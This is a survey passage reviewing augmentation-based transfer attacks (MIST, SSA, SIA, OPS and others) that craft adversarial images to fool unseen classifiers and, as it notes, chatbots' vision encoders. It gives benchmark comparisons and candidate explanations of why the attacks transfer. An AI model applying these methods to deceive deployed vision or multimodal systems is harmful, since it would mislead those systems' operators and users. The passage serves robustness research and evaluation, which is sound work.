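$$g_1=\nabla_{\tilde x}\big[\lambda L(f(\tilde x),y_1)\big],\qquad g_2=\nabla_{\tilde x}\big[(1-\lambda)L(f(\tilde x),y_2)\big]$$

In the cat and dog example, the gradient at the scores is now $(-\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ for the cat picture and $(\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$ for the dog picture, so each moves away from its own label and nothing cancels. The two pictures share one forward pass through the surrogate, but each needs its own backward pass. The attacker averages over 30 blends per step to reduce noise.

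Admix also ignores the gradient for the other picture's label, though, so the separation is not new for the cat picture. For the cat, the differences from Admix are a larger share of the dog picture, a random shift and no dimming. The separation mainly saves computation, because the attacker can use the same forward pass to attack the dog picture too.

Wang and Yin tested the parts of the method with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. One of the victim models was a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides the image into patches and computes how they relate to one another instead of using convolutions.

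| Attack | ResNet-101 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 68.2% | 22.1% |
| Admix without dimming | 76.7% | 27.5% |
| MIST without the random shift | 93.5% | 42.1% |
| Full MIST | 98.6% | 61.7% |

On the ViT, the random shift added 19.6 points, almost as much as the 20.0 points from mixing alone. A good part of MIST's advantage over Admix here therefore comes from shifting the second image, which has little to do with how the gradients are separated.

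The results also seem to conflict with the earlier tests of Admix, in which a mixup blend with only the original label did worse than Admix. MIST uses much the same blend and does better than Admix. The number of copies may explain part of this, because a half-and-half blend gives a noisy gradient and MIST's success kept rising until it averaged the gradients from about 30 copies. The surrogates also differed, and the MIST ablation removed Admix's dimming. Neither paper tests which of these differences matters.

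Wang and Yin's main result comes from tests on eight classifiers, four convolutional and four transformer-based. They made adversarial images on each classifier and tested them on the others. MIST succeeded 87.9% of the time on average, compared with 76.1% for SSA and 69.7% for the full version of Admix. MIST also used more copies than either of the other two methods.

### SSA: rescaling the image's frequencies

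An image can be written as a sum of cosine patterns, from uniform brightness through broad bands to stripes one pixel wide. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) calculates how strongly each pattern is present. Low frequencies carry the broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry edges and texture. For a square image $x$, the transform and its inverse are

$$X=AxA^{\top},\qquad x=A^{\top}XA,$$

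where $A$ is a fixed orthogonal matrix, meaning that $AA^{\top}$ is the identity. Nothing is lost in either direction.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, make each copy in four steps:

1. Add random Gaussian noise $\xi$ to the pixels, with a standard deviation of 16, the same as the perturbation budget.
2. Apply the DCT to each colour channel of the whole image.
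3. Multiply the strength of every frequency by its own random number between 0.5 and 1.5.
4. Apply the inverse transform to get back to pixels.

With $M$ for the grid of random multipliers and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the copy is

$$T(x)=A^{\top}\Big[\big(A(x+\xi)A^{\top}\big)\odot M\Big]A.$$

Take a single row of four pixels, $(120, 80, 80, 120)$, and leave out the noise. The DCT of a four-pixel row has four patterns, but this row contains only two of them: the flat pattern $\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$ with strength 200, and the pattern $\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$ with strength 40. Suppose the random multipliers are 1.2 and 0.5. The strengths become 240 and 20, and the inverse transform gives

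$$240\cdot\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)+20\cdot\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)=(130,\,110,\,110,\,130).$$

The row is now brighter and has less contrast. In a 299-by-299-pixel image, SSA changes almost 90,000 strengths per colour channel this way. According to Long and colleagues, the result looks like the same picture with altered colours.

During backpropagation, the gradient goes through the same rescaling. If the surrogate's gradient at the altered row is $(3,-1,-1,3)$, its strengths are 2 and 4. The multipliers change them to 2.4 and 2, and the inverse transform gives $(2.2,\,0.2,\,0.2,\,2.2)$. The two middle values have changed from negative to positive, so if this were the only copy, the attacker would brighten those pixels instead of darkening them.

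#### Does this imitate a different model?

Long and colleagues start from the idea that classifiers usually rely on the same parts of a picture, because the object is in one place, but on different frequencies. To measure this, they define the spectrum saliency map, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the strength of each frequency. A large entry means that a small change in that frequency would have a large effect on the loss. By the chain rule, the map is

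$$S=\frac{\partial L}{\partial X}=A\,G(x)\,A^{\top},$$

which is simply the DCT of the ordinary pixel gradient $G(x)$. It contains the same information, sorted by frequency instead of by position.

Averaged over all the test images, the maps of three ordinary classifiers and one defended classifier differed clearly from one another. The surrogate's maps, averaged over five SSA copies, covered almost all the frequencies that stood out in the other models' maps. Copies made with SI and Admix covered fewer. The team concluded that SSA simulates a more varied set of models than pixel changes do.

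This evidence is suggestive, but it rests on comparing pictures of averaged maps. Two models can be sensitive to the same frequencies and still have gradients that point in opposite directions. The paper also proves that the map of an SSA copy has the form $(S+K)\odot M$, where $K$ comes from the change in the surrogate's gradient when the image changes. The proof shows that this map differs from the original one, but not that it is closer to any victim's map. The multipliers in $M$ average 1, so their effect on $S$ disappears when the attacker averages over many copies. Any lasting change of direction has to come from $K$, and only experiments can show whether that change helps.

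The experiments did show a large benefit on the classifiers of the time. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and 1,000 images, momentum alone fooled Inception v4 50.6% of the time, using one gradient per step. SSA with momentum fooled it 88.2% of the time, using twenty gradients per step. As with SI and DI, these figures can't be used to rank SSA above Admix because the baselines differ. Momentum alone had scored only 43.6% in the Admix paper.

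To test whether the frequencies themselves matter, Long and colleagues removed the DCT and applied the random multipliers directly to the pixels. Average success fell with every surrogate, by 15 points for Inception v3. But this alternative was harsh, because multiplying each pixel by its own random number covers the picture in speckle. A pixel of 200 can become anything from 100 to 300, regardless of its neighbours. Rescaling frequencies mostly changes broad shading, where most of an image's strength lies. The added noise doesn't contribute to this difference, because the DCT of independent Gaussian noise is also independent Gaussian noise of the same size.

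SSA worked best when it applied the DCT to the whole image rather than to small blocks as JPEG compression does. The transforms took 0.60 of the 1.89 seconds needed per image on Inception v3, nearly a third, and about 15% of the time on the slower Inception-ResNet v2.

Jiang and Chen found that adding DI to SSA lowered attack success by 15.6 points when the surrogate was adversarially trained, but by only 0.6 points when it was an ordinary model. In a separate test, the resizing caused most of the loss and the shift caused almost none. They considered whether SSA acts like a filter that weakens fine detail and so makes the surrogate's gradients more consistent, but their test did not support applying that explanation, and they list the interaction as unresolved.

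### SIA: a different change for each block

SI, Admix and SSA each apply one kind of change to the whole picture. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability*, argue that this limits how varied the copies can be. SIA splits the image at random positions into a grid of three by three blocks, and draws a transformation for each block independently:

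$$\tilde x=\begin{pmatrix}T_1(x_1)&T_2(x_2)&T_3(x_3)\\T_4(x_4)&T_5(x_5)&T_6(x_6)\\T_7(x_7)&T_8(x_8)&T_9(x_9)\end{pmatrix}$$

There are ten transformations to choose from. Five rearrange the block's pixels: horizontal and vertical shifts, in which pixels that leave one side return on the other, horizontal and vertical flips, and a 180-degree rotation. The other five dim the block, add noise to it, shrink it and enlarge it again, remove the highest 40% of its frequencies, or set 10% of its pixels to zero. For a fixed split, there are $10^9$ ways to assign the transformations, not counting their random settings.

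Some of these changes are drastic. The noise, for example, is uniform between 0 and 1 on a scale where 1 is white, and SIA clips anything above 1. A pixel with a value of 200 out of 255 therefore turns white about 78% of the time, and a clipped pixel passes no gradient back. The blocks stay in place, so a dog's head remains at the correct end of its body. Wang and colleagues call this arrangement the image's structure and argue that it keeps the copy recognisable to people and to the surrogate.

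The attacker averages the gradients of 20 such copies. SIA was least successful on every victim when it used a single copy, and using more than 20 did not improve success further. Grids finer than three by three slightly reduced success, which the team attributes to added gradient variance.

With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and seven other classifiers as victims, momentum alone succeeded 59.7% of the time on average, while SIA succeeded 92.1% of the time. Using only one type of transformation in every block gave at least 67.3%. Removing any one of the ten types lowered SIA's average to between 88.3% and 90.7%, so no single type is essential. Applying the transformations to the whole image, nine times in a row, also beat momentum alone but did worse than applying them block by block. When each of eight classifiers served as the surrogate, SIA beat the next best method by 14.3 points on average.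 The other methods included SSA with 20 copies and Admix with 15, so unequal computation cannot explain SIA's lead over SSA.

Wang and colleagues attribute better transfer to more varied copies, as long as the object remains recognisable. As evidence, they measured how far the copies differ from the original with LPIPS, a score based on the internal features of a neural network, where 0 means no difference. SI scored 0.48 and Admix, which transferred better, scored 0.73. But SSA scored only 0.34 and transferred better than either in most of the paper's tests, so how different a copy looks is a poor guide to transfer on its own.

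The blocks may not need to stay in their original arrangement. A later method, BSR (block shuffle and rotation), shuffles and rotates the blocks, so the dog's head may end up behind its tail. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, BSR had a slightly higher average success rate than SIA.

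## How large are the gains on classifiers when the methods are compared fairly?

The original papers do not provide a common test for ranking the methods, but the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues does. The team generated every adversarial image on ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, the usual perturbation budget, and ten steps with momentum. The target models included three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The benchmark's overall average also covers five defences and ResNet-50 itself, which hides the difference between convolutional networks and transformers. The transformer results matter more for chatbots, whose vision encoders are usually transformers.

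The table gives success rates on two victims from each family. Every row except the first includes momentum.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Momentum only | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| DI | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| TI | 57.9% | 38.9% | 15.3% | 19.0% |
| SI | 70.2% | 52.1% | 24.5% | 43.5% |
| Admix | 79.9% | 67.7% | 32.5% | 58.2% |
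| SSA | 88.8% | 83.1% | 50.7% | 75.7% |
| SIA | 94.3% | 83.1% | 50.0% | 83.6% |
| BSR | 96.8% | 90.8% | 54.3% | 84.7% |
| DeCoWA | 98.7% | 94.2% | 59.8% | 75.6% |
| L2T | 95.1% | 90.7% | 63.2% | 86.4% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

The last three methods are newer. DeCoWA warps the image as if it were printed on rubber. L2T learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that this kind of search takes far more computation than a single transformation. OPS combines various transformations with random perturbations of the image.

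Transformers were harder to fool with every method. Momentum alone succeeded on an average of 49.6% of images across the three convolutional victim models and 22.8% across the four transformers. SIA reached 90.0% on the convolutional models and 74.2% on the transformers, and OPS reached 98.7% and 94.8%. Unlike the other methods, TI slightly lowered the average on both families when added to momentum. It raised the average against the five defences from 31.5% to 37.7%, which fits its original purpose of attacking defended models.

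Newer methods were not always better. ATTA, LPM and MaskBlock all came after DI, but their overall averages were between 39.7% and 41.8%, well below DI's and barely above that of momentum alone.

### Unequal numbers of copies

A fair comparison needs more than the same surrogate, budget and number of steps, because methods can also differ in how many copies they use per step. Wang and colleagues give the number of copies only in the code that accompanies their paper. The original DI uses one copy per step and SSA and SIA use 20, so some of the gap between rows of the table may come from extra computation.

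The benchmark's results for DEM suggest how much this matters. DEM is a variant of DI that averages the gradients of several copies, each resized by a different factor. Its overall average was 68.1%, compared with 49.6% for DI, 56.6% for Admix and 68.7% for SSA. Averaging over more varied resizing was thus enough to raise DI's score above Admix's and almost to SSA's. DEM also beat SIA on the three convolutional victims, by 91.1% to 90.0%, but SIA did better on the transformers, by 74.2% to 65.3%.

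In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of the number of copies directly. They considered only half of the transferability comparisons in earlier work to be fair. One example is VT (variance tuning), which computes extra gradients at noisy versions of the image. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, VT with 20 copies succeeded 68.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for DI with one copy. When DI also used 20 copies, its success rate rose to 76.5%, higher than VT's.

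The team then gave five augmentation methods five copies each and ran them for 50 steps on a ResNet-50 surrogate. DI came first on all four undefended victims. On ViT, it succeeded 36.9% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the attack without augmentation, 29.5% for SI and 26.5% for Admix. Zhao and colleagues conclude that DI and TI, which move or resize the picture, are better than methods that change its pixel values. The evidence is strong for DI but weaker for TI, since VT beat TI on Inception v3 and ViT.

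Admix therefore beats DI comfortably in one benchmark and loses badly in the other. The number of copies is only one possible reason for the gap. Zhao and colleagues tested each method's core idea separately and without momentum, while the original Admix also includes SI's dimmed copies. Their results don't show that the full version of Admix is weaker than DI, but its original lead clearly depended on more than the mixing.

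They also tested the images on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial classifier, and counted any change in its top label as a success. The attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images without augmentation, 65 with DI, 62 with TI, 66 with SI and 67 with Admix. These are too few images to rank the four augmentations, and the results provide no evidence that DI's lead on the open classifiers carries over.

### Steps, surrogates and weak baselines

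The number of steps can also bias the comparison. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks converged within ten steps and that running them for longer sometimes reduced transfer. Augmentation attacks without momentum needed more steps, so the team gave them 50. Testing every attack at ten steps can therefore underrate those without momentum, while a momentum baseline may have overfitted by step 50. They recommend plotting success against the number of steps instead of choosing one number in advance.

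Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, built a benchmark called TA-Bench to deal with several of these problems. They used ten models of different designs, and each served in turn as the surrogate with the other nine as victims. The perturbation budget was 8/255, half the usual one, and the attacks ran for 100 steps. Every augmentation method used one copy of the image per step.

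The choice of surrogate had a large effect. With the strongest combination of augmentations in TA-Bench, images made on ViT fooled the other models 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.4% for images made on Inception v3. Inception v3 was the worst of the ten surrogates, yet the main tests in the papers on DI, TI, SI, Admix and SSA all used it. The nine victim models differ slightly between surrogates, but this is unlikely to explain the 26-point gap.

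A newer method can also look better because its baseline averages fewer gradients. The attacks VT, IR and TAIG were introduced as better ways to compute the gradient or define the loss, but they also average gradients over many altered copies of the image. Li and colleagues compared each with a simple attack that used the same kind of alteration and the same number of gradients, but not the method's main innovation. The simple attack transferred better in all three comparisons, so the gains in the original papers may have come mostly from augmentation and averaging.

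Measured success also depends on how researchers feed images to the victim model. Many classifiers resize and crop a picture before processing it, but earlier studies often skipped this step. In one test by Li and colleagues, with a plain attack on ResNet-50, including the victims' normal preprocessing reduced average success from 13.8% to 12.2%. Wang and colleagues point out that some studies test images with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file cannot store. They recommend saving each image as a PNG or JPEG before testing it.

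### Did the newer methods keep their lead?

The best combination in TA-Bench used DI, TI, random noise, random removal of patches from the perturbation, and a variant of momentum. It raised average success from 8.4% for plain iteration to 57.6%, with only one gradient per step. Adding SI lowered success by 0.7 percentage points, and adding Admix lowered it by 1.7. Li and colleagues suggest this happened because the altered images no longer resembled anything the surrogate had learned to recognise. However, they used default settings throughout and only one copy per step, so the noise from mixing could average out only across steps. Admix might still help with more copies or gentler settings.

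This was an exception, as using more types of augmentation generally gave better transfer. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) exhaustively tested 128 combinations and similarly found that adding another type usually increased transfer or left it unchanged.

Other kinds of attack can also lose their advantage when the baseline already uses strong augmentations. NAA, which disrupts the surrogate's internal features, raised average success in TA-Bench from 8.4% to 27.4% when added to plain iteration. It reached 57.4% when added to the best combination of augmentations, slightly less than the combination alone. Some methods designed for particular network architectures kept an advantage.

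TA-Bench appeared too early to include most of the top methods in the 2026 benchmark. *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them with equal numbers of copies, using the same budget, ten steps and momentum. With a ResNet-18 surrogate and ten copies, the success rates against the transformer CaiT were 55.0% for OPS and 54.0% for SIA. With 101 copies, they were 82.6% and 66.2%. Against the convolutional ResNet-50, OPS was well behind SIA with ten copies (79.8% against 88.4%) but almost level with 101 (94.0% against 94.9%). OPS's large lead in the 2026 benchmark may therefore depend heavily on how many copies it uses.

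The ranking also changed with the surrogate. At 21 copies with ResNet-101 as the surrogate, OPS fooled ViT 72.9% of the time, 21 points more than SIA. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, SIA did better, fooling ViT 48.0% of the time compared with 42.8% for OPS.

Liu and colleagues introduced their own method, FRO, in the same paper. It stretches and shrinks parts of the image, then tilts the whole picture in perspective. FRO beat OPS and SIA on CaiT at every number of copies, reaching 73.5% with ten copies and 85.0% with 101. However, they tuned FRO's settings with the same ResNet-18 surrogate, measuring success on convolutional and transformer victims, and took OPS and SIA unmodified from a public library. That gives FRO an advantage even when the number of copies is equal. Results for two other methods, CWT and SID, are harder to use because the paper's tables give conflicting rates for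 them at 21 copies.

The newest augmentations probably improve on DI, especially against transformers, where SIA's lead over DEM is too large to dismiss. But Liu and colleagues left DI out of their comparison, so the size of the improvement with equal compute is uncertain.

### Gains over the attack without augmentation

The table below shows the average gain in percentage points. The first two columns of figures come from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which adds each method to a ten-step momentum attack but does not use the same number of copies for every method. The last two come from Zhao and colleagues, who used five copies and 50 steps without momentum. They tested three convolutional victims (DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and Inception v3) and one transformer (ViT). Both studies used ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

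The two studies' results differ most for TI, probably largely because they implemented it differently. Wang and colleagues describe the version that blurs the gradient, while Zhao and colleagues appear to shift the image itself, since they use random copies. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred better with real shifts than with the blur.

| Method | Three convolutional victims, copies vary | Four transformers, copies vary | Three convolutional victims, five copies | ViT, five copies |
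|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | +15.2 | +17.7 | +24.0 | +15.7 |
| TI | −1.7 | −4.3 | +20.0 | +13.3 |
| SI | +12.7 | +15.4 | +15.1 | +8.3 |
| Admix | +25.5 | +27.8 | +9.2 | +5.3 |
| SSA | +36.5 | +44.9 | not tested | not tested |
| SIA | +40.5 | +51.4 | not tested | not tested |
| OPS | +49.1 | +72.0 | not tested | not tested |

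## Why was augmentation expected to improve transfer?

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for these gains, all based on classifiers. They overlap, and several could be true at once. Each relies on a property of ImageNet classifiers that a network trained on captions may not share, so each leads to a prediction that could fail on another kind of model.

### The image overfits its surrogate

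Training adjusts a network's weights to fit one set of data, and testing on new data shows how well the result generalises. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SI, compares an attack to this process. The pixels correspond to the weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the victims to the test data. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values to adjust, and an attack on one surrogate fits all of them to a single training example. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes preventing overfitting to the surrogate as the shared rationale of the augmentation attacks.

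Plain iteration behaves as the analogy suggests. The pattern that Dong and colleagues found on Inception networks also appears in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where a single full-sized step fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate far less often than plain iteration (49.2% against 99.6%) but fooled all seven undefended victims more often. Overfitting can also set in partway through an attack. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) found that a momentum attack transferred best at an intermediate step, much as a network can get worse on new data if it is trained too long.

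Some of the apparent overfitting comes from the optimiser rather than from a shortage of "training data". The update rule keeps only the gradient's signs, so the attack takes full-sized steps even at the end. *The Power of Decaying Steps* replaces these with steps that shrink over time, without adding altered copies of the image. With a ViT surrogate, this raised a momentum attack's success rate on Inception v3 from 47.3% to 53.0%. It also made transfer more stable from step to step, even for attacks that already used TI or SI.

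If augmentation helps mainly by reducing overfitting, an attack without it should reach its best transfer to another kind of model early and then decline, and augmentation should reduce that decline. If transfer kept rising with more steps and augmentation still helped, reduced overfitting could not be the main reason.

### One surrogate acts like several models

In this analogy, models play the role of training data, so an altered copy of the image counts as extra data only if it makes the surrogate behave like a different model. Lin and colleagues argue that any loss-preserving transformation $T$, such as SI's dimming, does this. They treat $f'(x)=f(T(x))$ as a new model and call the procedure model augmentation.

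The evidence was the test described earlier, in which dimming clean pictures hardly changed the average loss of four convolutional networks. The attack, however, dims adversarial pictures. The new "models" also share all their weights with the old one, which limits how different they can be. If a transformation preserved the loss exactly for every image, it would add nothing, as the calculations for TI and SI showed.

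A useful transformation must therefore change the surrogate's behaviour without ruining it. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* finds a similar trade-off for attacks on several real models at once. It splits the transfer error into a part that depends on how vulnerable the surrogates are to the image and a part that depends on how diverse they are, and shows that vulnerability and diversity are hard to maximise together.

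Results from *The Ultimate Combo* are consistent with this explanation. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, a combination of DI, SI and TI had an average success rate of 81.8% on the other ImageNet models. Adding greyscale copies raised it to 87.0%. Adding sharpened copies instead lowered it to 80.1%, adding copies redrawn in the style of a Picasso self-portrait lowered it to 73.5%, and adding CutMix, the patch-pasting method, lowered it to 54.0%. Greyscale probably disturbs the surrogate's loss much less than CutMix does, although success rates alone cannot show this. SIA is harder to reconcile with the explanation, since it turns many of the pixels in some blocks white and still transfers very well.

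*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (2024) adds random noise to the surrogate's intermediate features instead of altering the image, and this also improves transfer. The result supports the idea of imitating several models, but altering the image is only one way to do so and may not be the best.

If the explanation also applies to vision encoders, a transformation should help an attack on one only if it leaves the encoder's loss nearly unchanged. The useful transformations could differ from those for Inception v3, because an encoder that divides the picture into fixed patches may react differently to resizing. The explanation would not hold if the transformations that changed the loss most also helped the attack most.

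### Averaging removes the surrogate's noise

A gradient may contain a part that would also work on other models and a part that reflects the quirks of the surrogate. For one pixel value, write the gradient from copy $i$ as

$$g_i=s+u_i,$$

where $s$ is the shared part and $u_i$ is the surrogate-specific part. Treat $u_i$ as random, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the specific parts of any two copies. The average over $n$ copies is $s+\frac1n\sum_i u_i$, and the variance of its specific part is

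$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\Big)&=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big)\\&=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}.\end{aligned}$$

If the specific parts are independent, $\rho=0$ and the variance is $\sigma^2/n$. Averaging enough copies would then remove the specific parts almost completely, leaving little besides $s$. If the specific parts are correlated, the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, no matter how many copies the attacker uses. If the copies are identical, $\rho=1$ and averaging does not reduce the variance.

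The attack uses only the sign of the average, so its success depends on how often that sign matches the sign of $s$. The table assumes that the specific parts follow a bell curve. It uses invented values, $s=1$ and $\sigma=3$, chosen to make the specific parts larger than the shared part.

| Correlation between copies | 1 copy | 5 copies | 20 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 77% | 93% | 100% |
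| 0.1 | 63% | 74% | 81% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 67% | 68% | 68% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes much of the benefit. Some correlation is likely, because every copy passes through the same weights. If the surrogate relies too heavily on fur texture, for example, it will probably do so in every resized copy. More copies cannot average this out, but adding a different surrogate might. A stronger transformation could also lower the correlation, but it might also weaken $s$.

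The classifier results fit the formula reasonably well. Giving DI 20 copies instead of one improved its transfer, while MIST stopped improving at about 30 copies and SIA at about 20. DI worsened transfer from the adversarially trained surrogate, which also fits if that surrogate's gradients already contained little noise. But none of these experiments separated $s$ from $u_i$, which would also require gradients from other models.

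*The Ultimate Combo* includes a proof that one kind of averaging makes the gradient smoother. Suppose that the surrogate's gradient $G$ never has a length greater than $K$, and that the attacker averages it over copies with Gaussian noise $\xi$ of standard deviation $\sigma_\xi$. The averaged gradient $\hat G(x)=\mathbb{E}\,G(x+\xi)$ then satisfies

$$\lVert\hat G(x)-\hat G(x')\rVert\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{K}{\sigma_\xi}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

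The distributions of noisy copies of two nearby images largely overlap, so the images' average gradients over those copies must be similar. More noise increases the overlap and tightens the bound on how much the average gradients can differ. (The paper prints $\sigma_\xi^2$ in the denominator, but its integral works out to $\sigma_\xi$.) The proof extends to other smooth kinds of added noise. Resizing, dimming and mixing are not noise of this kind, and the team does not claim that all its augmentations meet the proof's conditions.

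Averaging could smooth the gradient towards the surrogate's persistent quirks, so a smoother gradient does not necessarily work better on the victim. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025), Wu and colleagues found in 2018 that an uneven loss surface harms transfer, and in 2021 Yang and colleagues derived a lower bound on transfer that depends on both the models' smoothness and how similar their gradients are.

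Researchers can test this explanation for a vision encoder by measuring its gradients before running any attack. If it is correct, gradients from different copies should differ, and averaging them should bring the result closer to the gradients of other encoders. If the copies' gradients are already similar, augmentation should add little.

### Augmentation finds flatter regions of the loss

An adversarial image might sit on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss or on a broad plateau. The victim's loss surface differs slightly, so it may not have the same narrow peak, but a broad plateau probably still overlaps with a region of high loss. Researchers borrowed this idea from research on model training, where some evidence links flat regions of the loss to better performance on new data.

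A short calculation shows how averaging might lead to such regions. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature, and let $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ be the sum of its diagonal. For small noise with variance $\sigma_\xi^2$ in each pixel value,

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(x+\xi)\approx L(x)+\frac{\sigma_\xi^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

At a peak, the loss surface curves downwards, so $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ is negative. With $\sigma_\xi^2=1$, a sharp peak with a loss of 10 and $\mathrm{tr}\,H=-8$ has an average loss of 6, while a broad peak with a loss of 9 and $\mathrm{tr}\,H=-2$ has an average loss of 8. An attacker who maximises the average therefore prefers the broad peak.

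However, averaging does not guarantee a flatter result, because where the surface curves upwards, the same formula rewards more curvature. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, treat the curvature of a classifier's cross-entropy loss as never negative near the image, which holds as long as the network's internal units do not switch on or off.

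RAP (reverse adversarial perturbation) looks for flat regions directly. At each step, it finds the nearby point where the loss is lowest and raises the loss there:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \min_{\lVert r\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon_r}L\big(f(x+\delta+r),y\big)$$

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, RAP succeeded 78.9% of the time on average against the three convolutional victims, compared with 65.0% for VT, which uses gradients at noisy copies. Against the four transformers, RAP did slightly worse than VT, at 43.1% compared with 46.7%. Both did much better than momentum alone. The two attacks also differ in ways other than flatness, but the reversal suggests that flatness on a convolutional surrogate may be less useful against a different architecture.

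The most direct evidence for flatness comes from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which measured how much the surrogate's loss varied around images made with nine attacks. Attacks that produced images with flatter loss around them transferred better, and the correlation was very strong. The nine attacks included momentum, RAP and similar methods, but not DI, SI or image mixing. A correlation across so few attacks could also have another cause, such as some of them averaging more gradients.

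Theorists disagree about whether flatness improves transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) reports experimental support but acknowledges that a theoretical analysis is lacking. In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2023) question the belief that flatter images transfer better and derive a bound on transfer that challenges it. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives another bound and concludes that the belief is justified. This second bound also includes a term for the discrepancy between the surrogate and victim models, so flatness on the surrogate is not enough if the victim is very different.

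Flatness alone is not enough. A clean image that the surrogate classifies confidently can lie in a very flat region, but the loss there is close to zero and the image fools no model. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) also argues that the loss must be high as well as flat. A fair test on encoders would compare images with the same surrogate loss. If flatness helps transfer, the flatter images should transfer better, and the augmentations that help most should produce flatter images.

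### Augmentation weakens interactions between pixels

Suppose changing either of two regions of the picture alone raises the surrogate's loss by 1, but changing both raises it by 5. The extra 3 comes from the interaction between the two changes. Wang, Ren and colleagues argue that strong interactions are a sign of overfitting, because the perturbation relies on a combination of changes tailored to the surrogate.

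Let $v(S)$ be the effect of the attack when only the regions in $S$ keep their changes, and let $\Delta_a(S)$ be the amount by which $v$ rises when region $a$ keeps its change too. The interaction between regions $a$ and $b$ is

$$I_{ab}=\mathbb{E}_S\big[\Delta_a(S\cup\{b\})-\Delta_a(S)\big],$$

where $S$ is a random set of other regions. The definition comes from game theory, where it measures how much two players gain by cooperating. If $v$ measures the increase in loss and a quadratic function approximates that loss, the interaction between two single pixel values is $\delta_a H_{ab}\,\delta_b$, the product of their changes and the corresponding entry of $H$. This makes it another measure of curvature, taken around the clean image.

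The quadratic approximation also shows why iteration strengthens interactions. In a direction where the loss has curvature $\lambda$, many tiny steps of total length $\beta$ multiply the original gradient by $(e^{\beta\lambda}-1)/\lambda$, whereas one large step multiplies it by $\beta$. With $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=2$, the factors are about 3.2 and 1. An iterated attack therefore concentrates on the directions where the surrogate's loss curves most.

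Wang, Ren and colleagues attacked ResNets and tested the images on DenseNets, then did the reverse, and found that perturbations with weaker interactions transferred better. They also proved, using approximations, that averaging over Gaussian noise tends to weaken interactions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues extended the argument to twelve methods, including momentum, RAP and an attack that uses random masks, but not DI or TI. The proofs rely on the quadratic approximation and ignore the sign and clipping operations that real attacks use.

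In a more direct test, Wang, Ren and colleagues added a penalty for interactions to the attack. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, success on Inception v4 rose from 37.6% to 63.0%. But to estimate the penalty, their IR attack repeatedly erases the perturbation from 32 of the picture's 256 regions, or from the other 224. Optimising over many copies with part of the perturbation erased is a form of augmentation. The simpler attack that beat IR in TA-Bench used the same kind of alteration without the penalty, so the improvement may have come from averaging over the altered copies.

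Weaker interactions can reduce transfer when the victim resembles the surrogate. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, adding the penalty to another strong attack, SGM, raised success on Inception v4 from 62.8% to 79.5% but lowered it on the closely related DenseNet-201 from 98.5% to 94.3%. The same could happen with a chatbot whose vision encoder is closely related to the surrogate.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues use class labels to explain why interactions harm transfer. If the surrogate ranks "dog" second for an image of a cat, the attack pushes the image towards "dog", which is less useful against a victim that ranks "horse" second. Noise makes the surrogate's probabilities more even, so the attack concentrates on lowering the score for "cat". Feature matching has no list of classes, and it deliberately pushes the image towards one target. Researchers could still measure interactions with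 the cosine similarity as $v$. If augmentation improved transfer between encoders without weakening those interactions, this explanation would not apply to feature matching.

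## What do mixing and more varied optimisation paths add against image-text retrieval models?

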